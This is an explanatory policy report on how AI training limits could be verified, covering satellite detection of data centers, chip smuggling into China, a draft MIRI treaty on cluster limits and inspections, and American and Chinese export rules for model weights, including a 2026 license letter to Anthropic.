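Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, staff usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or older databases, and then study satellite images. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the walls, because the chips produce so much heat. Rows of backup generators stand beside the building. A nearby substation connects it to the grid, although in China a building often covers the substation.

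The cooling units also indicate how much computing a site can hold. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from its type, floor area and fans. From the total capacity, Epoch works out how much power the computers can use, and then how many chips that power can run. At Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit document corresponds to almost the same figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

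Most estimates are rougher. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. When its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They therefore compare sources where they can. One source is the air quality permit that operators normally need for diesel generators, since the application may list every generator and include blueprints. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

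A state hiding a data center would not announce it or publish its permits. Even though most operators are open about their sites, Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch acknowledges missing many sites below 100 megawatts. This is a serious gap for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a 90-day training run of that size needs only about 45 megawatts. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of chips and has no obvious fans outside.

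Intelligence agencies have better images, as well as intercepted communications and informants. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that agencies could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Nobody has published a test of these judgments against a state that was trying to hide such sites. Rival governments would also need to agree on how to interpret the images. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch's published method does not detail how to analyze the images.

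Satellite images can't show what the chips at a site are computing, and often don't show who is using them. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site only as speculation. A thermal image or an electricity meter would also show whether the chips are busy. Training tends to use more of a chip's capacity than answering questions does, and Scher and Thiergart give 40 and 20 percent as an illustration. But an operator willing to let a training run take twice as long could perhaps slow it until the two looked alike. Inspectors can therefore use remote observation to choose which sites to visit.

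It can provide that list early if the state has to build the site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A state that moves chips into an existing building gives no such warning.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that had the chips could hide it. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of power capacity. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, so in three years new chips could do the same cluster's work with about a quarter of the power.

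Searching for buildings would also turn up many sites that have nothing to do with AI. More than 80 percent of data-center electricity goes to other computing, including classified government networks, so inspectors would demand access to some of a state's most sensitive sites and mostly find no AI chips there. Chip production is much more concentrated, with fewer than 20 factories able to make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and buildings but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

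The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require monitoring to start when factories make the memory and logic chips and continue through packaging, sale and transport until the finished product is installed at a declared site. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a register of new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the register. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips can train the same model whether it makes up 10 percent of the world's chips or 1 percent. Inspectors therefore also have to find older chips, including any that smugglers have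 already moved.

### Smuggling under American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. In one respect they are a harder test than a treaty would be, because China does not cooperate and selling the restricted chips is legal there.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power. It combines two calculations of the same quantity:

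- Diversion: Epoch added up the chips that, according to indictments and investigative reporting, left legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It allowed for false or overstated claims, and assumed that investigators and reporters notice about a quarter of all smuggling. The result is about 530,000.
- Resale: Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each most likely handling somewhere between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for chips that bypass these sellers, it arrived at about 700,000.

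Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling comes to light, so the assumption that a quarter does is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two of the known cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000.

Other estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does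 China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its resale calculation from CNAS.

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but the gap is consistent with smuggling on the scale Epoch describes.

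The width of Epoch's range matters more to a verifier than its midpoint. The high and low estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about forty times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. An inspector who started compute accounting in China from these figures could not rule out a hidden run, even if the declared sites passed every check. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, and most of the chips may do ordinary commercial work. The estimate also excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

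### What the checks caught

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where the license says it should be and is being used as agreed. For chips, the most useful check compares the number a company imported with the number inspectors can find. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment across its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The comparison showed that about 50,000 might be missing, but not where they had gone, and Epoch's model allows that none of them reached China.

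Another visit had the narrower purpose of checking that the equipment was properly installed. A broker who called himself William had arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Such a visit can confirm that the chips work where they are installed without checking whether they should be in that country.

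American prosecutors charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The case is not yet proven in court. According to the indictment, the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, which a visit might have revealed. Officials had noticed something, since the Commerce Department stopped shipments to the company long before the charges became public. In a smaller case, against the firm Hao Global, 1,776 H100s reached China, according to a plea deal.

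The Supermicro case shows how slowly this kind of detection can work. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, the servers hold about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days if one developer had them all. There is no evidence that anyone used them for such a run. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) dates the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder to March 2026, more than nine months after the deliveries.

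American policy has since loosened. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that lets officials license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and estimates that it could permit up to a million chips. More legal sales would help a verifier because a license records the buyer and the quantity, but the verifier would also have to check the use of more chips in China.

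### Checking location from a distance

Most smuggling cases begin with a chip that the seller can no longer locate. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) sets a deadline of one year after the bill becomes law. The methods it lists include signals exchanged with a trusted server, regular on-site audits, and certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips abroad. An exporter might be able to comply through audits or certificates, without any new technology in the chip.

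The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defense bill. A related measure would pay people who report chip smuggling. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that it passed the Senate in May 2026 and then awaited action in the House.

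The technology was less advanced than the legislation. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing chips had no firmware for tracking their location, and that owners could refuse an update that added it. They thought a version able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, although engineers might retrofit chips within one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Location checks would help most with new chips sold to buyers who expect to keep doing business with the seller. If a chip stops responding, the seller no longer knows where it is but still knows which buyer to question.

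### Many small clusters

A state with unregistered chips could also spread a training run over several sites, as Google did with its Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split among twenty data centers with 5,000 chips each. If it cost 30 percent more than the same run at one site, a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

The obstacle is that ordinary training requires sites to exchange gradients after every step. For a model with 2 trillion weights, one exchange over a link of 25 gigabits a second takes about 11 minutes, so 10,000 steps would require 74 days for transfers alone. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their results. Combining them every hundred steps reduces the total transfer time to about 18 hours, but the copies diverge in between, which can make training less efficient.

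MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses a training method that needs little communication as a test case for bandwidth limits, and notes that later methods, including Streaming DiLoCo (2025), may need even less. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish training across a few large clusters from training on volunteers' computers, and warn that both could make runs harder to detect and to shut down. A hostile government is more likely to use clusters it controls, because volunteers would know about the project.

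MIRI's draft agreement tries to cover small clusters by setting very low limits. MIRI believes that superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, could cause human extinction, and it wants to halt progress toward it. It concedes that governments do not yet have the political will. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold discussed so far, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners must place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over any network.

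The authors chose the limit of 16 because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They also set target times, measured from the start of the agreement, for authorities to locate clusters of each size. The table compares these targets with the length of a training run. It uses MIRI's assumption that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, 2.5 times the rate used earlier, and extends the calculation to 10^26 FLOP.

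| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Target for locating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls just before a run of 10^24 FLOP could finish, which leaves almost no room for delay. The deadlines are goals, and nobody has shown that a government could meet them. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow far more time. A single cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach it, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites, unless small clusters work together.

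The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers unless they also restricted research on algorithms, as the draft proposes.

### Closing a gap in the draft

Under the original definition of a cluster, someone could hide thousands of chips by splitting them into small groups, each below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and connecting them over ordinary internet links. The draft already banned this, but an inspector who found one group would see what looked like a legal installation, and its owner could deny any connection to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports on a simulator built to study this problem, which extrapolates from published experiments to networks much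 larger than anyone has tried.

In response, MIRI added a memory limit. A group of chips now also counts as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group could previously stay below the limit on computing power and still hold a large model. The model with 2 trillion weights in the earlier example fills 2,000 gigabytes, not counting the extra data needed for training. No group below the new limit could hold that model, so it would have to be split across groups that constantly pass intermediate results to each other.

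MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and requires five times as many groups. The network would need tens of thousands of groups, each visited by technicians, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep this secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends chip tracking and forensic accounting, because buying so many chips leaves financial records.

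How safe this is depends on each group's risk of exposure, which nobody knows. Suppose there are 20,000 groups and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed during the run, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is exposed is 86 percent. If the risk per group is ten times smaller, that chance falls to 18 percent. A state that uses soldiers on closed bases could make the risk very small, and finding one group would not necessarily expose the whole network.

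MIRI also relies on governments finding a very large share of existing chips when the agreement begins. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the search missed one in ten, 200,000 would remain, enough for 12,500 groups of 16. At the earlier rate and with no loss from working together, these groups could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Even if spreading the chips out wasted nine-tenths of their capacity, the run would take less than five months. A network of small clusters looks impractical mainly if the initial count of chips is good, and the smuggling estimates give little reason to expect a good count.

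### Inspecting a suspected site

Inspectors can check records before entering a suspected site. Electricity records may show that a supposed factory uses too much power, and sales records may show that chips went to a company with no known data center. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing the technicians who install cooling systems and servers, and visiting aluminum smelters, which draw as much power as a large data center, to make sure nobody has converted them into data centers. Once inside a building, inspectors should easily see whether it is a data center. They can then count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register before trying to determine what the chips have been doing, which is harder.

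The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice. The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year. However, an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China must approve each one by consensus, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The other government would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and decide how much the refusal proves.

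Twenty inspections a year are enough to follow up good leads but not to search at random. If a country has 500 buildings that could hold a cluster and only one of them actually holds one, twenty random visits have a 4 percent chance of finding it. Splitting the training run across twenty of those buildings would make each site less conspicuous, but it would raise the chance that inspectors find at least one to about 56 percent.

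Whether inspectors arrive in time depends mostly on when the suspicion arises. Suppose a 90-day run is under way on 32,000 chips in a converted building. If an analyst notices the power use on day 60 and the governments need a week to approve a visit, inspectors arrive on day 68, about three weeks before the model is finished. If the analyst notices it on day 85, they arrive after the run has ended. They could still seize the chips and prevent the next run, but searching vehicles at the gate would not contain the finished model, because its weights can leave over a network link.

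## American and Chinese export rules for model weights

An export rule requires a company to get a license before it sends a controlled item abroad. The United States and China have both written such rules for finished models, but neither applies in full. The American rule dates from January 2025 and is still in the federal code, but officials do not enforce it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department separately ordered one company, Anthropic, to get licenses for two named models. China published a draft in October 2026 and already requires exporters to register transfers. A government that relied on these measures would get most of its information from the companies.

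### The American rule of January 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. It tightened controls on chips and added model weights to the list of controlled items under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covers the weights of closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training took 10^26 operations or more. This total includes fine-tuning and other later training but excludes data collection and preparation.

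The Bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It did not control smaller models because copies of them were already stored around the world. It wanted to examine every transfer of larger models because it reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

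Exporters needed a license for every destination. Officials would normally grant one for 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and normally refuse one for anywhere else. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. A French laboratory could therefore have needed an American license to send its own model to a Brazilian company.

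Several exemptions narrowed the control:

- Anyone could export published weights. The same was true of modified versions, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if its training took less compute than matching the best published model would. The Bureau expected nobody to bother stealing a model weaker than one they could download.
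- Companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 listed places could receive weights without a license, at home or in most other countries, if they met security conditions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were off limits.
- Those companies did not need a license for their own foreign employees.
- Customers abroad could still use any model over a network.

The exemption for weaker closed models raises the threshold as open models improve. If someone publishes the weights of a model so capable that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with less than that becomes exempt. The publisher need not be American, so a Chinese developer could narrow the American control by releasing a strong model. To check a claimed exemption, an official would have to know how much compute the closed model took and how much it would take to match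 the open one. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to make the comparison with open models, but exporters could also classify their models themselves.

The allowance for modified open models is just as hard to check, because the finished weights don't show how many operations went into training them. If matching the best published model takes 10^26 operations, the limit on extra training is 2.5 × 10^25. A company that added 2.4 × 10^25 operations to a published model could export the result without a license, while one that added 2.6 × 10^25 would need one.

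Companies that received weights under the license exception had to store them in a facility that met three paragraphs of the Bureau's security guidelines. Chip exporters using the same exception had to obtain a signed certificate from the recipient and, for large orders, send it to the Bureau. According to *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online regulations, the certificate covered only hardware. The Bureau would therefore have received no certificate when a company moved weights abroad under the exception, although weights are far harder to trace than chips.

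### Withdrawn but still in the code

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The security conditions for stored weights would have applied only from January 2026. No exporter had to classify a model under an enforced rule, so there is no evidence of how honestly or accurately companies would have done so.

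The rule still legally existed more than a year later, although many accounts, including ChinaTalk (2026), call it rescinded. As of August 7, 2026, the federal code still contained the license exception for 4E091 weights and its storage condition. The law firm Miller & Chevalier found in mid-2026 that the Bureau had not formally rescinded the rule but was not enforcing it.

The Bureau had tried once to finish rescinding the framework. On February 26, 2026, it sent the White House budget office a final rule whose stated aim was to rescind portions of it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau withdrew the rule by mid-March.

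Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also examined the withdrawal after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO agreed with the Commerce Department that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but decided that the instruction not to enforce counts as a rule. The law requires agencies to send rules to Congress, and the Bureau had not sent this one.

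### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Such a letter notifies a single company that it needs a license for particular items. This one required a license before any export or transfer of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

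Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected that a narrow bypass should not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it complied by disabling both models for everyone.

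The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau require a license when an item is too likely to reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Bureau a factual basis for concern about those services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these legal grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeds the government's authority.

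Anthropic stated only that it had to disable the models to ensure compliance. Mayer Brown reports that the company could not block only foreign persons at short notice. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) attributes the shutdown to Anthropic's inability to verify each user's nationality in real time. A network address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and the rule also covers foreigners inside the country. Payment cards and email addresses do not prove citizenship either. Many people reach a model through another company's product, in which case Anthropic may see only that company's account.

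Checking identity documents would have taken time and still let some foreign users through. If 100 million users were foreign and the check wrongly passed one in a thousand of them, 100,000 people would have had access that the letter forbade.

The government eased the controls in steps. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. The Commerce Department reversed its decision on that model separately, according to an article in Lawfare.

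The complete shutdown was unusually easy to verify, because an official with an ordinary account could confirm that the models did not respond. The exemption for trusted partners was harder to check, because officials would need to know which organizations had access, which of their employees used it, and whether anyone shared a login. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If the company kept only those records, an auditor who arrived two months after a violation would find little evidence of it.

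### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export the state prohibits or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters need a license for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. The proposal would restrict the core technology of the largest models, including their weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk also lists important checkpoints and methods for making training and use more efficient.

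A model would come under the rule if it met any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

Akin and ChinaTalk both read the tests as alternatives. As of October 20, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by outside estimates, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. If a model had to meet all three tests, the rule would have covered none of them. Because one test is enough, it could cover four that exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

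A model can have that many parameters and still take relatively little compute to train. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each fragment of text. Take a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 95 billion of them at a time. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each fragment, training on 30 trillion fragments takes

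$$6 \times 95\times10^{9} \times 30\times10^{12} \approx 1.7\times10^{25}$$

operations, about a sixth of the threshold. If the model used all its parameters every time, the same training would take 4.3 × 10^26.

An official who has the weights file can count a model's parameters without knowing anything about its training, whereas a figure for training compute has to come from records or an outside estimate. The parameter test is therefore much easier to enforce, though ChinaTalk points out that developers could avoid it by releasing models with just under 2 trillion parameters.

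Officials can also check the top-ten test from public sources, once they decide which sources count. The draft refers to mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organizations and large industrial platforms without naming any. It lists overall performance, specialized abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often customers call the model as measures, and allows others. Different rankings often disagree, and a weak but popular model could qualify through its call volume. Rankings also change every few months, so a model could need a license in October and be exempt by December because newer models had overtaken it.

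The draft has separate entries for models that are trained on sensitive Chinese data and offered as services. It prohibits export if the state classes the data as "core" and requires a license if the state classes it as "important". An official enforcing these entries would have to know what data the developer used.

Exporters must already register any transfer of the listed technologies before making it. This requirement took effect on October 16 and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers transfers that had begun but were not complete on October 16. The events that require registration are transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology to a foreign entity, giving a foreign entity ownership or control of it, and any others the Commerce Ministry later specifies.

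ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a registry and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. It links the foreign-control event to Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Chinese authorities reversed that deal after a security review. Under the new rule, they could stop a similar one by refusing an export license.

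Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final catalogue. Akin's summary, published on November 20, still describes the additions as a proposal, but it also refers to the comment deadline as upcoming. According to the summary, the list of technologies and the range of activities that exporters must register are both unsettled.

### What counts as an export

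Sending a file of weights to a foreign company is an export in the ordinary sense. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Whether hosted access counts as an export is disputed.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The January 2025 rule was consistent with that position and did not restrict hosted access, but the letter to Anthropic treated hosted access as a controlled release. Mayer Brown notes that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that existing law does not. The firm also sees a gap in the letter, which treats the model itself as technology. The law defines technology as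 information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter does not identify that item.

According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's accompanying statement, no license is required for access to restricted models through an app or a network, or for small versions that run on a user's device. Running a restricted model on servers abroad requires a license. A customer in Singapore could use a large Chinese model hosted in Shanghai without a license, but the developer would need one to install the same model in a Singaporean data center. The ministry says it may grant automatic authorization in some cases, such as for Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers overseas.

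| Event | American rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company receives the weights | License or exception | License | License |
| The developer stores weights on its own servers abroad | License, or exception with security conditions | License | License, perhaps automatic |
| A customer abroad uses the hosted model | Free | License | Free for restricted models |
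| A foreign employee works with the model at home | Free for companies from the United States and the 18 listed places | License; exemption for Mythos 5 from June 26 | Not among the events listed for registration |
| Someone exports weights that are already public | Free | Not relevant to these closed models | Free |

If export rules cover only the weights, inspectors would mainly need to know where the files are stored and who receives them. If the rules also cover hosted access, inspectors would need customer identities and usage records too, which raise privacy questions and involve far more people. The narrower rule is easier to enforce, but it lets a foreign army use a model as a paying customer unless another rule forbids it.

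Mayer Brown warns that the letter, read broadly, could apply to any company whose foreign customers or employees use its AI products remotely. On a narrower reading, the Bureau was concerned only with the hacking abilities of two models. The firm suggests that the Bureau could publish technical criteria in its holding category for newly controlled items. Developers could then tell in advance which models would cause concern.

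### Checking what companies report

All three measures rely on the company to report, but they differ in who decides whether a model is controlled and in what officials can check the report against.

| | American rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the model | The exporter, or the Bureau if asked | The Commerce Department, by name | The exporter when it registers, subject to official decisions on licenses |
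| Who reports the transfer | The exporter, if it applies for a license | Anthropic, by applying for a license | The exporter, before the transfer |
| What record exists | Applications, and files that exporters keep for five years | License decisions, the list of exempt partners, account records | Recipient, user, end use, technology code and secrecy grade |
| How a false statement could come to light | Training logs, cloud bills, informants | Test accounts, access logs, informants | Public rankings, parameter counts, foreign business deals, informants |

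The Chinese registry would give officials a list of transfers even if they refused none, which is an advantage over the American rule. If a foreign cloud company advertised a large Chinese model that was not on the list, officials could ask its developer for an explanation. The American exception for trusted companies would have produced no such list for weights. The Bureau estimated that the whole rule, including its provisions on chips, would bring only 800 additional submissions.

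But a registry of this kind mostly detects careless violations, because both sides of a secret transfer will keep quiet about it. Registration also gives the other country no assurance, because each government collects the records for itself.

The American and Chinese rules both use training compute to define which weights they control. An official who finds a model's weights on a foreign server cannot tell from them whether training took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26. Enforcing a rule on weights therefore requires much of the evidence that inspectors would need to enforce a limit on training.

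Even good evidence about the hardware may leave the answer open near the threshold. Suppose officials know that a developer ran 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At a peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The total depends on the share of that peak the developer actually achieved:

| Share of peak speed | Training compute | Subject to the compute test |
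|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 40 percent | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the threshold |
| 50 percent | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

A developer who wanted to avoid licensing could claim 30 percent. To refute the claim, officials would need to obtain logs from the run or repeat part of it on their own machines.

If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company's bills can provide independent evidence of how many chips the developer used and for how long. A developer that owns its chips has no outside supplier with such records. The January 2025 rule included a warning sign for cloud companies, called red flag 28. If a cloud company helped train a 4E091 model for a customer with headquarters outside the United States and the 18 listed places, it was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a license or tell the customer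 to apply. Red flag 28 did not require the cloud company to send its billing records to the government.

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic named the models, so nobody had to calculate how much compute had been used to train them. A government can do this when it knows that a model exists and what it can do, but a list of names cannot cover a model that a developer is hiding. The list would also need updating whenever a developer renamed a model or trained a new version.

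Investigators usually discover a false statement only after the weights have gone abroad, so deterrence depends mostly on the penalty. If a company has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least twenty times the gain from the transfer to deter it. A fine may deter a company that wants to sell a model, but it means little to a government that supports the transfer.

### Open-weight release and the limits of export law

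Publishing a model's weights ends control over later copies. Anyone who downloads the file can alter it, rename it and pass it on without contacting the developer again. If 1,000 people download a model on its first day and the developer then withdraws it, ten copies remain even if 99 percent of those people delete theirs. Any one of the ten is enough to make the model widely available again.

The American rule of January 2025 excluded published weights, and the Chinese draft also exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. The draft is less clear about what a developer must do before first releasing a new model. The ministry lists open-source technologies among the cases that might receive automatic authorization, which implies that some developers would have to apply for it. The registration form also requires exporters to describe any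 exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

The Bureau exempted open models in 2025 because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and considered the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also valued the work that open weights allow small companies and independent safety researchers to do. It based the exemption on the models of that time and promised to keep watching the risks.

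A Just Security article argues against controlling open models through export law. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. The article argues that this would hold back American research while doing little about the risks abroad, and would hardly affect misuse at home.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Judging by the measures the two governments have tried, the most obvious chokepoint is the developer's decision to publish, when the weights are still in only a few places. A government could require tests or a license at that stage, and it could easily see whether the developer complied, because an open release is public. Cloud companies are another chokepoint, since most people who want to run a very large model have to rent the hardware.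 A license condition could require cloud companies to refuse certain customers even when the weights are free to download. Such a condition would not stop a state or a company with its own chips.

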